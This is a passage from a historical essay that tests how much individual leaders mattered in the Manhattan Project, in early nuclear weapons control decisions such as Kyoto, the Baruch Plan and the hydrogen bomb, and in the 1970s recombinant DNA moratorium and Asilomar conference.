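Germany's war office had a secret uranium project by the spring of 1939. In April 1942 German physicists built a small reactor assembly that produced more neutrons than it absorbed, which Ord puts three months ahead of the Americans. But after Albert Speer, the armaments minister, heard the physicists' estimates in June 1942, the government did not go on to a full programme.

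*Are you really in a race?* (Belfield, 2022) gives three reasons why Germany did not prioritise an atomic bomb. Speer and the physicists expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war. Germany needed the labour and raw materials for other weapons. Werner Heisenberg, the leading physicist on the project, also could not rule out that the reaction would ignite the atmosphere. This last reason comes from Speer's memoirs and probably mattered least.

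Speer was right about the time. A German programme that started in June 1942 and took 34 months, as Groves's did, would have finished in April 1945, when Allied armies were already across the Rhine. It would also have had to build enormous plants under heavy bombing. Approving the programme would probably not have given Hitler a bomb, so the decision barely passes the action test.

Money alone doesn't explain the difference. The American project cost about 0.4% of national output in its peak year. Based on the economic historian Mark Harrison's estimates of wartime output, the same spending would have taken about 1.4% of Germany's output and 3.2% of Japan's, which would have been heavy but not impossible. Ord points out that Germany spent more on its V-2 rockets than the Americans spent on the bomb, though it may not have been able to afford a second project of that size.

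Germany had also driven out many of the people it needed. About half of the German nuclear physicists whose work other scientists had cited before 1933 emigrated, and some, like Frisch and Peierls, then worked for the Allies. This was a loss of many scientists, rather than of a single exceptional leader like the Groves or Oppenheimer of legend. If any individual explains it, it is Hitler. Most other possible chancellors would not have expelled Jewish scientists in 1933, so he may have affected the German bomb more through that policy than through his decisions about uranium.

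Japan had about 100 researchers working on a bomb and very little uranium. In 1943 a group of physicists advising its navy concluded that a bomb was possible in principle, but that probably not even the United States could build one during the war. They were right that Japan couldn't, but the United States did. With so few researchers and so little uranium, a leader like Groves could have done little to change the outcome in Japan.

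Soviet physicists had an official programme from 1939, but the German invasion of 1941 pushed it aside. In early 1942 Georgy Flerov, one of the physicists who had measured the neutrons in Leningrad, noticed that articles on fission had stopped appearing in American and British journals. Szilard and Breit had arranged this silence to keep Germany ignorant, but Flerov concluded from it that both countries were working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to tell Stalin.

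Stalin's government had better information than Flerov's letter. John Cairncross, a Soviet spy in London, had passed on a summary of the MAUD report in September 1941. But in 1943 the revived project had only about 20 scientists and 30 support staff, and a couple of tonnes of uranium when a graphite reactor needed about 50 tonnes. Even a leader who believed every word of Flerov's letter could not have done much more while the German army was deep inside the country.

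On 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin put the Soviet bomb project under a special committee led by his security chief, Lavrenty Beria, and gave it first claim on labour and materials. Any Soviet leader would probably have given the bomb this priority. The Americans had just shown that a bomb worked, which removed the main risk in paying for one, and the Soviet Union now had a powerful rival that had one. Stalin's order fits the structuralist account better than any other decision in this history.

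### A race against Germany

Many of the Allied scientists joined because they thought Hitler might get the bomb first. Belfield argues that they kept racing Germany after it had dropped out in 1942. He thinks their main effect was to bring nuclear weapons forward, plausibly by a decade, because any government would have struggled to justify the cost in peacetime. A bomb that arrived in the mid-1950s would have come after Stalin's death, when an agreement to control it might have had a better chance.

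In the comments on the essay, one reader objected that this relies on hindsight, because given what the scientists knew in 1941, it was worth a great deal to prevent even a modest chance of a Nazi monopoly. Belfield largely accepts this, and had written in the essay that the scientists were arguably right at the time. Another reader complained that he had picked two cases in which people overestimated a rival and hardly discussed cases in which they underestimated one. Belfield replied that he meant the two cases as a warning, not as evidence of a general pattern. Ord also considers the race reasonable, though he thinks signs of American work slightly sped up the German project.

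The estimate of a decade is the weakest part of the argument. The United States would have had to hold back through the rest of the war, and Britain and the Soviet Union would have had to not take up the work soon afterwards, though both had physicists who knew that a bomb was possible. Each step is plausible, but all of them together are less likely. Belfield's argument about information is stronger. The Allies did surprisingly little spying on the German project, and American officials became confident that there was no German bomb only in late 1944, when their troops captured laboratories and papers.

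In the autumn of 1944 Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at Los Alamos, learned that Germany had no serious programme, and resigned. He was the only scientist to leave for that reason, and the work went on as before. One resignation among thousands of scientists fails the action test almost by definition, though a few dozen at once might have passed it.

### How long the secret kept

The Soviet Union tested a bomb on 29 August 1949, so the American monopoly lasted just over four years. Ord says people often credit Soviet spying with saving one to two years. Igor Kurchatov, who ran the Soviet project, noted in 1944 that his latest batch of stolen documents came to about 3,000 pages. Ord estimates that key ideas leaked between two months and two years after each breakthrough, despite the isolation of Los Alamos and the Army's security rules.

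He infers that spying will usually work against such a project. He mentions the main objection, that only the Soviet Union managed it, with help from communist sympathisers whom other countries didn't have. His conclusion conflicts with Grace's less than it may appear to, because withholding a paper can work against a rival who relies on the journals, as Germany did, but does little against one with agents inside the laboratory.

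No single spy was essential to the Soviet bomb project. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist with the British team, gave the fullest account of the implosion bomb, but Theodore Hall and David Greenglass, both at Los Alamos, also passed on parts of the design. Without Fuchs, Soviet physicists would have had less detail and more to check, and might have lost some months.

Ord concludes more broadly that individuals mattered a great deal. He lists 16 people, from Szilard to Truman, some of whom may have moved the date of a working bomb by a year or more. He admits that the list is subjective and favours people whose actions are easy to see and turned out to be important. He also recommends Richard Rhodes's *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*, a long narrative history and one of his main sources, for a sense of how much depended on individuals. Detailed narratives tend to give readers the impression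 that a lot did, which is consistent with Tetlock and Lebow's experiments. Wellerstein says that popular accounts dwell on individuals and ideas, while scholars pay more attention to the large organisations that produced the material. About 125,000 people worked on the project at its peak, and 60% of the money went to the site in Tennessee.

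## Using and controlling nuclear weapons, 1944–1950

As the Manhattan Project neared success, a few politicians and officials had to decide whom to tell about the bomb, how to use it and who should control it afterwards. The replacement test is easier to apply to them than to the physicists, because the law or a party convention had often determined who would succeed them.

### Bohr's warning

By 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr thought that hiding the bomb from the Soviet Union, then an ally, would lead to an arms race. He told Winston Churchill this in May and Franklin Roosevelt in August (Zaidi and Dafoe, *International Control of Powerful Technology*, 2021). Bohr wanted the Americans to tell Stalin about the project and open talks on controlling it. His memorandum for Roosevelt did not explain how anyone would verify an agreement or what would happen to weapons already built.

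Churchill was hostile to Bohr. Roosevelt, who avoided disagreeing with people to their faces, let Bohr leave thinking he had made an impression. In September the two leaders agreed to keep the bomb secret from the Soviet Union and ordered inquiries into Bohr because they feared he might leak information about it.

Other people in their posts might have listened. Sir John Anderson, the minister who oversaw British atomic research, had already suggested telling the Russians. Early in 1945 Churchill advised the King to make Anderson prime minister if both Churchill and his foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, died. Henry Wallace was US vice president until January 1945, and he led the first ballot for renomination in July 1944 before the Democrats switched to Harry Truman, so a small change to history could have made him president. According to History Is Now Magazine, a Wallace presidency would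 have meant no policy of containing the Soviet Union, no Marshall Plan and no NATO.

Bohr's proposal does much worse on the action test. Stalin's spies had been reporting on the bomb since 1941, so an official announcement would have revealed more to him about American intentions than about the weapon. It might have made him less suspicious, but it would hardly have persuaded him to stop a programme he had restarted in 1943.

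### Truman's non-interference

Truman knew almost nothing about the bomb when Roosevelt died on 12 April 1945. Wellerstein (2025), in *The Most Awful Responsibility*, doubts that he ever really decided to use it. The project didn't need his direction to continue, he was content to delegate, and nobody seriously debated whether to drop the bomb. Groves brought a 23-page memorandum, which Wellerstein published with the book, to Truman's first full briefing on 25 April. The meeting lasted no more than 45 minutes, and Truman complained that he didn't like reading papers.

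Groves took a similar view. In a passage of his memoirs reprinted on the blog Isegoria, he called Truman's decision "one of noninterference". He also compared Truman to a little boy on a toboggan, which Troy Media's *Maj. Gen. Leslie Groves had a reputation for getting things done* finds partly true. Groves had an interest in playing down the president's role, but the orders support his account. Malloy's *Four Days in May* identifies the closest thing to a presidential directive as a message of 25 July from the acting army chief of staff, approved by Secretary of War Henry Stimson. It listed four cities and told the air force to drop further bombs as they became ready.

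Truman could have forbidden the attack, so his consent passes the action test. It fails the replacement test about as clearly as any decision in this history. With no vice president after April, the secretary of state was next in line under the law at the time, and from July that was James Byrnes, who had already recommended using the bomb on Japan without warning. Truman also believed he was carrying out Roosevelt's wishes. Any successor would have had to explain to Congress why he had left a two-billion-dollar weapon unused while Americans were dying in the Pacific.

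Some of the project's scientists did object. In June a committee at the Chicago laboratory, led by the physicist James Franck, argued that a surprise attack would destroy the trust needed for international control. It proposed demonstrating the bomb to other countries in a desert or on a barren island. Four senior scientists, including Oppenheimer and Fermi, replied that they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war. In July Szilard and 69 others petitioned the president not to use the bomb unless Japan had seen detailed surrender terms and refused them. In his interview with Fred Freed (1963), Groves said the Chicago scientists had time for "academic discussions" because he was keeping them on hand in case the plutonium plant had trouble.

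Groves's office held the petition until 1 August, and Truman never saw it. Reading it would probably have made no difference to his decision. The Allies had published surrender terms on 26 July and Japan had not accepted them, so Truman could have told himself that he had met Szilard's condition, even though the terms did not mention the bomb.

### Stimson and Kyoto

Stimson, by contrast, changed the plan. Wellerstein writes on his Nuclear Secrecy Blog that the target committee put Kyoto first in May 1945. The city had more than a million people, war factories and mostly wooden houses, and the committee thought that the residents of an intellectual centre would better appreciate the weapon's significance. The planners had picked the roundhouse in the railway yards as the aiming point.

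Stimson told Groves on 30 May that he did not want Kyoto bombed. Groves kept trying to put it back on the target list, and Stimson twice took the matter to Truman. Stimson had visited the city in the 1920s, and he argued that destroying it might turn the Japanese towards the Soviet Union after the war. Truman agreed on 24 July, and Nagasaki was added to the list only then.

Groves later said that Kyoto would have been the first city bombed. Stimson's deputy and eventual successor, Robert Patterson, had no known attachment to Kyoto, and a secretary without one would probably have accepted the committee's choice. Stimson saved the city, but his decision did not reduce the number of bombs dropped and may have led to many deaths in Nagasaki.

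The argument over Kyoto also seems to have misled Truman. He wrote in his diary on 25 July that the target would be "a purely military one" and that soldiers and sailors would die, not women and children. Wellerstein believes Truman meant this, because Stimson had exaggerated the contrast between Kyoto and the other cities. Most scholars read the entry differently, and Truman may well have been deceiving himself about the terrible thing he was about to authorise. But his behaviour after Nagasaki fits Wellerstein's reading rather well.

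### How the president came to control the bomb

On 10 August, the day after Nagasaki, Groves told General George Marshall, the army chief of staff, that another bomb could be ready by 17 or 18 August. Marshall wrote on the memorandum that nobody should release it over Japan without the president's express authority. Wellerstein (2018), in *Groves to Marshall on third atomic bomb (with reply)*, connects Marshall's note with the diary of Henry Wallace, by then secretary of commerce. Wallace recorded that Truman told his cabinet that day that he had ordered a stop to the atomic bombing. Truman said the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people was too horrible, and he didn't like killing "all those kids".

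The order did not save any city that month, because Japan announced its surrender on 15 August, before the bomb could have been ready. Truman had not renounced the weapon either. On 14 August, while still waiting for Japan's reply, he told a British diplomat that he now had no alternative but to order an atomic attack on Tokyo, according to a telegram discussed in Unredacted (2017), the National Security Archive's blog.

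Byrnes or anyone else in Truman's place might also have taken personal control of atomic attacks on 10 August. Japan had just offered to surrender if the emperor kept his powers, and an unplanned atomic attack could have wrecked the talks. But Truman let the ordinary bombing continue, which suggests that he objected to this weapon in particular.

The rule that the president decides whether to use nuclear weapons mattered more than the pause. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the weapons to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission. Truman had at first backed a bill that the army preferred, and scientists and Senator Brien McMahon did much to defeat it. When the military asked for custody of the bombs during the Soviet blockade of Berlin in 1948, Truman refused, and a policy paper later that year left any decision to use them to the president. The arsenal was very small. Zaidi and Dafoe report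 that one war plan of January 1946 assumed 196 bombs when the country had about seven, and that Truman was visibly shocked when he learned the real number in 1947.

In 1951, during the Korean War, Truman moved a few nuclear weapons into military custody. The review *Eric Ross on Alex Wellerstein’s The Most Awful Responsibility* (Ross, 2026) describes this as part of an unspoken bargain, because Truman wanted to dismiss General Douglas MacArthur and needed the other commanders' support. Truman's successor, Dwight Eisenhower, gave the armed forces most of the stockpile and let some commanders use nuclear weapons in certain emergencies. Civilian custody therefore lasted little more than a decade, though the principle that only the president can order a nuclear attack remains today.

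Wellerstein goes further, arguing that Truman's control of the weapons helped to prevent their use and make non-use normal. Lauder finds the case compelling in another review, *The Burden of the Bomb*. Ross is also impressed but wishes Wellerstein had traced Truman's influence through later administrations. This is a fair complaint, because the claim depends on what those presidents would have done without Truman's example. The claim is stronger for Korea, where the United States was losing ground late in 1950. A president who had handed the bombs to his generals might have found it hard to take them back.

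Wellerstein called Truman "a very incurious man when it came to nuclear matters" in the earlier blog post. He is kinder to Truman in the book, but the two judgements are compatible, since a president can insist on making the final decisions about a weapon without studying it closely.

### The Baruch Plan

The most detailed American proposal for international control was the Acheson–Lilienthal report of March 1946. It is named after Dean Acheson, the under-secretary of state, and David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power company, but Oppenheimer supplied many of the ideas. The report assumed that inspectors could not reliably stop a country from diverting uranium from its own plants into bombs. It therefore proposed that an international authority own the uranium mines and run every dangerous plant.

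The authority would spread its plants among several countries. If one government seized those on its territory, the others would know at once and have plants of their own. Countries could still run power reactors on "denatured" fuel, which the planners wrongly thought would be very hard to turn into a weapon. The United States would hand over its bombs only at the end of a series of stages, and the report did not specify when the country would stop making them.

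To reassure Congress, Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan at the United Nations. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for other people's ideas. He added punishments for violators and insisted that no member of the Security Council could veto them. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* notes that the report had deliberately left out both subjects. Baruch also wanted a survey of Soviet uranium at the start and left more of the mining to private companies.

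Baruch presented the plan on 14 June 1946. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed instead that countries ban atomic weapons, destroy them within three months and leave enforcement until later. He also insisted on keeping the veto. In December ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for Baruch's version, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet Union could still block the plan in the Security Council, so it went no further.

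Another negotiator would almost certainly have behaved differently from Baruch. Acheson thought the quarrel about the veto was pointless, because if a great power broke the treaty, the others would have to threaten war whatever the Security Council's rules were. Truman soon regretted choosing Baruch. These facts alone would suggest that one man's vanity ruined an agreement.

Even without Baruch's changes, the main Soviet objections would have remained. *Pravda* complained that the Americans could go on making bombs through most of the process, which the Acheson–Lilienthal report would also have allowed. Stalin did not want foreign inspectors in the country, and American generals would not have trusted a treaty without them. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that failure was "overdetermined", meaning that any one of several causes would have been enough to produce it.

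The Soviet documents mostly support them. In the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, the historian David Holloway discusses Stalin's telegrams to his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, in late 1946. In November Stalin approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies, which could be read optimistically as a sign that he was open to an agreement. But Holloway thinks the two men wanted to look reasonable and to deny the Americans any political gain from their monopoly. Stalin's crash programme to build a bomb was already more than a year old. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb. This is a late recollection, but it fits what Stalin was doing at the time.

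Suppose that Stalin had a 5% chance of accepting the original report and no chance of accepting Baruch's version, and that the US Senate had a 50% chance of approving a treaty. Then Baruch's changes reduced the chance of a treaty by 2.5 percentage points. These figures are guesses, but the effect is small unless Stalin was much more likely to accept the original report than the archives suggest.

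Changing the Soviet leader might have mattered more. Zaidi and Dafoe mention one historian's speculation that if Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945, his successors might have been more accommodating. His death then would have been a modest change to history, since he was seriously ill that October. But the successors would have included Molotov and Beria, and they would still have faced a rival with a nuclear monopoly. Hatz reports an argument by Boudreaux and colleagues that the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 became possible only when each superpower was vulnerable to the other. That condition was not met in 1946, when only the United States had the bomb.

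Some people preferred force to a treaty. Several US air force generals favoured attacking the Soviet Union before it had a bomb, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted the United States at least to threaten war. Even a more aggressive president than Truman would have found an attack difficult, because the public was tired of war, the country had only 13 bombs at the end of 1947, and the air force did not know where most of the targets were.

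### The decision to build the hydrogen bomb

The Soviet test of August 1949 revived interest in the hydrogen bomb, or "Super", which Edward Teller had promoted since the early 1940s. A hydrogen bomb uses a fission explosion to set off fusion, the joining of light nuclei such as those of heavy hydrogen. Physicists expected it to be about 1,000 times as powerful as the bombs of 1945. In October 1949 Lewis Strauss, one of the five atomic energy commissioners, urged his colleagues to start an intensive programme to develop it.

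The commission consulted its General Advisory Committee of scientists, which Oppenheimer chaired. York's *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* examines the committee's report of 30 October, which had been secret for 25 years. All eight members present opposed an all-out effort to build the Super. Six wanted the United States to promise never to build it, saying it might become a weapon of genocide. Fermi and Isidor Rabi wanted to link the promise to a worldwide pledge. The committee also recommended more fission bombs, especially for battlefield use, so it did not oppose nuclear weapons in general. It gave "an imaginative and concerted attack on the problem" a better than even chance of success within five years, although critics later alleged that it had played down the Super's prospects.

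Oppenheimer himself probably had little effect on this advice. James Conant wrote the majority's statement, and Fermi and Rabi used stronger language than the majority. Glenn Seaborg, the one absent member, had written that he could not conclude the country should hold back, but one vote would not have changed the result.

Lilienthal, who now chaired the commission, agreed with the scientists, as did most of its members. Strauss wrote to Truman in November to argue the opposite. The Joint Chiefs of Staff and McMahon, who headed the congressional committee on atomic energy, also wanted the weapon. On 31 January 1950 Truman met his three advisers on the question for about seven minutes. He asked whether the Russians could build such a bomb, was told they could, and approved the work.

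Strauss and Teller argued early and loudly for the hydrogen bomb, but many others also supported it, including the Berkeley physicists Ernest Lawrence and Luis Alvarez. Without either man, Truman would still have heard the argument within weeks. If Truman had not been president, the office would probably have gone to Vice President Alben Barkley or to Thomas Dewey, the Republican he narrowly beat in 1948, and it is hard to imagine either refusing to pursue the bomb. York, who worked on the bomb, told the National Security Archive that after the Soviet test and the communist victory in China "some kind of reaction was necessary".

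Lauder thinks this decision fits the political scientist Warner Schilling's thesis that Truman preferred the smallest decision that would keep his options open. But authorising research was enough to start a programme that became very hard to stop. An essay in The New York Review of Books suggests that the two governments may have missed a real chance for arms control, because neither asked the other whether there was an alternative.

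There is a stronger case that Teller's technical work mattered. Calculations in 1950 showed that his original design would probably not work. Early in 1951, he and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found an arrangement in which a small fission explosion could ignite a fusion explosion of any size. Soviet physicists reached a similar design in 1954 and British physicists did so a few years later, so without Teller and Ulam, someone else would probably have found it somewhat later.

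### York's alternative histories

Herbert York went on to direct the weapons laboratory at Livermore, which makes him an unusual critic of Truman's decision. In the article, and again in *The Advisors* (York, 1976), he worked out what would have happened if Truman had taken the committee's advice. He assumed that the United States would have kept improving its fission bombs and that the Soviet Union would have ignored American restraint. He was more specific about his assumptions than most historians who use counterfactuals, and he gave dates, which they rarely do.

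York describes two alternative worlds, which differ only in when the Soviet Union tests its first true superbomb.

| Event | What happened | York's most probable alternative | York's worst plausible alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| American fission bomb of 500 kilotons | November 1952 | November 1952 or earlier | November 1952 or earlier |
| First American superbomb | November 1952 | September 1955 to April 1956 | September 1955 to April 1956 |
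| Soviet bomb that gets part of its energy from fusion | August 1953 | August 1953 | August 1953 |
| First Soviet superbomb | November 1955 | 1957 or 1958 | November 1955 |

In both alternatives, the Soviet test of August 1953 prompts the Americans to start a crash programme. At the pace of the real 1950 programme, they would have tested a superbomb by April 1956. York thought they would probably have been quicker, because by 1953 they had better computers and some experimental results on fusion. Truman's decision therefore brought the American weapon forward by about three years.

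York argued that this did little to make the United States safer. Even in the worst case, the Soviet Union would have led by a few months at most, and a country needs years to turn a first test into a usable arsenal. The United States would also have had a large stock of fission bombs, including some about as powerful as the Soviet bomb of 1953. York gave "much less than an even chance" to a best case in which the superbomb arrived late enough for Eisenhower and Nikita Khrushchev to agree to limit it.

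Soviet evidence that became available later weakens the best case. Klaus Fuchs attended a secret conference on the Super at Los Alamos in April 1946 (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 1990), and in 1948 he passed Moscow more material on it. The Soviet government ordered work on a hydrogen bomb that June, 19 months before Truman's decision. Andrei Sakharov, who did more than anyone to design the Soviet weapon, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin's government would have seen American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness, and continued its work either way.

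York's estimate of a longer delay in the most probable alternative is also doubtful. He thought that Soviet physicists had learned from the American test of 1952 that a much better design existed, and might have found clues in the fallout. Sakharov recalled that he and a colleague collected snow to look for traces of the test, but a chemist absent-mindedly poured the concentrated sample down the drain. However, Soviet physicists had Fuchs's hints from 1948 but found the better design only in the spring of 1954, soon after more large American tests. The American example may therefore have encouraged them even if they learned nothing from the fallout.

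These objections weaken York's argument about safety much less, because his worst case already assumes that the Soviet Union ignores American restraint and proceeds without delay. His argument is weaker on politics, because his calculations leave out the panic that a Soviet superbomb with no American equivalent could have caused in Washington for several months, even if the military balance had hardly changed.

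### Ranking the decisions

The table ranks the decisions by how much of the leader's personal effect remains after all three tests. Truman's two most famous decisions rank low because almost anyone in his place would have made them. Stimson's decision to spare Kyoto ranks first because hardly anyone else wanted to spare the city.

| Decision | Action test | Replacement test | Persistence test |
|---|---|---|---|
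| Stimson takes Kyoto off the target list | Passes: another city suffered instead | Passes: a different secretary would probably have accepted the planners' choice | Passes: the effect was permanent |
| Truman reserves the use of atomic bombs to the president | Passes for the rule, though it saved no city in August 1945 | Uncertain: others had reasons to take control, but perhaps not to keep it | Passes for the president's authority, fails for civilian custody |
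| Roosevelt and Churchill reject Bohr's advice | Weak: Stalin already knew about the project | Passes: Wallace or Anderson might have agreed | Doubtful: any trust gained might not have survived the quarrels of 1945 |
| Truman approves the hydrogen bomb | Passes: the American weapon came about three years sooner | Nearly fails: Barkley or Dewey would have approved it too | Weak: the Soviet Union caught up in 1955 |
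| Truman lets the bombing of Japan go ahead | Passes | Fails: Byrnes would have done the same | Passes: the effect was permanent |
| Baruch changes the plan for international control | Nearly fails: Stalin would probably have refused the original | Passes: Acheson would have left out the fight over the veto | Little effect to last |
| Szilard petitions against using the bomb | Fails: Truman never saw the petition | Passes: few others would have organised one | No effect to last |

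## Recombinant DNA, 1971–1982

Biologists began to restrict their own work on recombinant DNA before any government asked them to. They usually put the joined DNA into *Escherichia coli* (*E. coli*), a bacterium that lives in the human gut, so an escaped strain might settle in people and spread cancer genes or drug resistance. Nobody knew how likely this was, and finding out often required the same experiments that worried people.

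### Berg's shelved experiment

In June 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's group at Stanford, took a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory. She told the class that she planned to put DNA from the monkey tumour virus SV40 into *E. coli*. Robert Pollack, who taught the course, telephoned Berg to object. According to Time's *DOOMSDAY*, Berg listened politely but saw no reason for alarm. Laboratory workers had handled SV40 for years, and some early batches of polio vaccine had accidentally contained it, without apparent harm.

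Berg then consulted others, including virologists at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the Stanford geneticist Joshua Lederberg, and shelved the experiment that winter. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) recounts that Mertz had already told him she would not pursue it. In June 1972 she joined SV40 to bacterial DNA by a new and much easier method. At a meeting that August, someone asked whether she had put the joined DNA into bacteria, and she answered that she had sterilised it instead.

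Pollack's call probably only made the argument start sooner. *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* (Cobb, 2025) describes a summer school in Sicily that summer where about eighty people argued over Berg's plans until midnight.

Berg's decision had a larger effect. In March 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer put recombined bacterial DNA into *E. coli*, using the technique that Mertz had worked out with a colleague. Mertz could have tried this nine months earlier, and Yi argues that the restraint of Mertz's group gave Cohen and Boyer the opportunity. Berg and Mertz gave up the chance to be first, and may have delayed gene cloning (copying a chosen gene in bacteria) by some months.

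They did not prevent the kind of experiment that had worried Pollack. Scientists soon wrote to ask for plasmids, the small rings of bacterial DNA that carry genes into a cell, and Time reports that some of them planned the same tumour-virus work Berg had given up. Berg's decision passes the replacement test because other people evidently wanted to go ahead, but for the same reason its effect would not have lasted long without a wider agreement.

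### From one laboratory to a worldwide pause

Boyer described the new results at the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids in New Hampshire in June 1973, although Cohen had wanted to keep them quiet until publication. Two researchers asked the chairs, Maxine Singer of the NIH and Dieter Söll of Yale, for a discussion of the dangers. They got half an hour on the last morning, when many of the 130 participants had left.

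Those who remained agreed to ask the National Academy of Sciences for a panel of experts, but only a slim majority wanted to publicise the request, according to Peterson's *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research* (2010). Singer and Söll then sent a draft letter to all the participants. Support for it was strong, but again only a slim majority wanted *Science* to print it.

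The journal published the Singer–Söll letter in September. If a few people had voted differently, the letter would not have been published, but the Academy would still have received it and would probably still have asked Berg to lead the panel, as Singer suggested. Publication did help bring in the microbiologist Richard Roblin, who remembered the letter while preparing a lecture on bioethics, wrote to ask what had become of it, and ended up drafting the panel's report.

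Berg and six others met at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) on 17 April 1974. Berg recalled Norton Zinder saying that "if we had any guts at all," they would tell people not to do these experiments. The Berg letter, which the group published that July, asked scientists everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and experiments that would join DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or to other viruses. It also asked the NIH to write guidelines and proposed an international meeting.

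*Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) describes how the letter gained its eleven signatories. Berg had turned down Cohen's request to join the panel. The day after the meeting, Cohen learned that no plasmid specialist had attended and threatened to write his own letter. Berg then invited him to sign, and later added Boyer and two more Stanford scientists. So the signatories included some of the people with the most to lose from a pause. Reviewers at the Academy also changed the tone of the panel's letter from self-sacrifice by the signatories to an appeal to all scientists.

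As far as anyone knows, scientists in every country complied with Berg's letter. Leo Szilard had made a comparable request in 1939, when he asked physicists to keep their results secret, and Frédéric Joliot had refused. Berg had an easier task because the field was small, no war was coming, and a few public agencies paid for most of the work and could cut off anyone who ignored the letter. He was also asking people to postpone experiments, which was a smaller sacrifice than hiding results they already had.

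The pause lasted seven months and clearly passes the action test. Whether it depended on Berg is less clear. David Baltimore and Roblin came to the MIT meeting ready to recommend a pause, so either would probably have recommended one as chair. Lederberg, who worked on the same campus as Berg and already had a Nobel Prize, might have recommended caution and let the work continue. But the Academy was answering a letter about danger, so it had good reason to choose a chair who took the danger seriously. Berg's effect was therefore probably smaller than his later fame suggests.

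### Four days at Asilomar

About 150 scientists from 13 countries met at the Asilomar conference centre in Pacific Grove, California, from 24 to 27 February 1975. Berg chose the final list of guests. By the second day the guests were quarrelling. Ephraim Anderson, a British expert on intestinal infections, asked one panel's members which of them had handled organisms that could cause epidemics, and they sheepishly admitted that they had too little experience. James Watson, who had signed the Berg letter, called for an end to the pause.

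That afternoon Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, England, led a session on biological containment. Physical containment uses filters, airlocks and protective cabinets to keep bacteria in the laboratory. Brenner wanted scientists to also use bacteria, plasmids and viruses so weakened that they would not survive outside it.

Combining the two barriers is attractive because their chances of failure multiply. Suppose a litre of culture holds a trillion bacteria and one in a million escapes, so that a million get out. If at most one in 100 million can survive outside, which is close to the standard the NIH later set for weakened strains, the expected number of survivors is at most 0.01. The escape rate is invented, and the two risks may not be independent, but a weak enough strain makes even a laboratory with poor containment much safer.

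Brenner made people want to work on the idea, though he did not invent it and the plasmid specialists had already proposed crippled plasmids. That night a group sketched a safer virus for carrying genes, and Roy Curtiss in Alabama spent much of the following year developing a suitably weak strain of *E. coli*. Berg later recalled that the debate changed when people began to match the precautions to the estimated risk of each experiment. They could then disagree about safeguards without choosing between a total ban and no rules.

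On the third evening, lawyers addressed the meeting. Roger Dworkin explained how an injured person might sue for negligence or under strict liability, which does not require proof of carelessness. He also suggested that the secretary of labor might end up with authority over the research. Fredrickson thinks this frightened the scientists into closing ranks. Another lawyer, Alexander Capron, told them that the public would insist on a say. Fifty years later, he told Michigan Public (2025) that the participants "were mostly worked up about how exciting it will be".

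The organisers spent that night writing a statement and put it to the meeting the next morning, with a deadline of noon. Under its terms, most experiments could resume with precautions that depended on the risk, while the most dangerous would have to wait. Four or five people voted against it, including Watson, Lederberg and Cohen. Cohen objected that he had not seen the final wording. Anderson voted in favour because he hadn't had time to consider all the issues. The new NIH advisory committee met the following day and adopted the statement as interim rules.

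Berg's persistence at Asilomar probably affected how quickly work resumed, and how much credit scientists got for restraint, more than it affected whether there were rules. A less determined chair might have let noon pass without a vote, but the NIH committee already existed and would have had to write some rules even without an agreement.

### Scientists' interests and commercial pressure

The NIH issued its guidelines in June 1976. They banned several kinds of experiment and sorted the rest into four levels of physical containment, P1 to P4, with weakened bacteria for the riskier work. The NIH first relaxed the guidelines substantially at the end of 1978. By 1982 committees at the universities and institutes doing the research had taken over most of the remaining oversight. Baltimore, who had helped to organise Asilomar, and Allan Campbell had by then proposed making compliance voluntary,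 but the NIH kept it compulsory for the scientists it funded.

Two historians attribute this course mainly to the interests of the people involved. Sheldon Krimsky, in *Genetic Alchemy*, stressed how the organisers chose the participants and limited the subject. They invited mostly molecular biologists, who depended on the technique, and few experts on infectious disease or workplace safety. They also treated the problem as laboratory safety, which molecular biologists could claim to manage, and set aside the question of whether to alter genes at all.

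In *Molecular Politics*, a comparison of the United States and Britain, Susan Wright argued that scientists first acted to keep control of their own field, and that companies and governments then pressed for weaker rules because they wanted the new industry. Science for the People's *Dealing With Experts*, a 1977 critique by radical scientists, makes a similar argument about individual careers, that people who exploited a discovery quickly gained publications, posts and entry to business.

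The first part of this explanation fits Asilomar fairly well. Baltimore warned the audience at the start that if they could not agree, there was nobody else to turn to, and several participants feared that governments would impose a ban. The explanation fits the Berg letter less well, because in July 1974 there was little public pressure for a pause, and the simplest way to protect the field would have been to say nothing. Watson and Lederberg, both ambitious scientists, came to think the whole exercise was a mistake.

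Commercial pressure came too late to explain the pause. Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method in November 1974, and Boyer and the investor Robert Swanson founded Genentech, the first company to rely on recombinant DNA, in April 1976. Wright's argument fits the relaxation after 1978 better, but the evidence about risk had also changed by then. At a meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977, experts on infection concluded that the usual laboratory strain, K-12, could not easily become an epidemic germ. Biologists discovered the same year that many animal genes contain long interruptions that bacteria cannot remove, so those genes would seldom work in bacteria. In an NIH test of a mouse tumour virus, bacteria carrying the virus's DNA were far less infectious than the virus.

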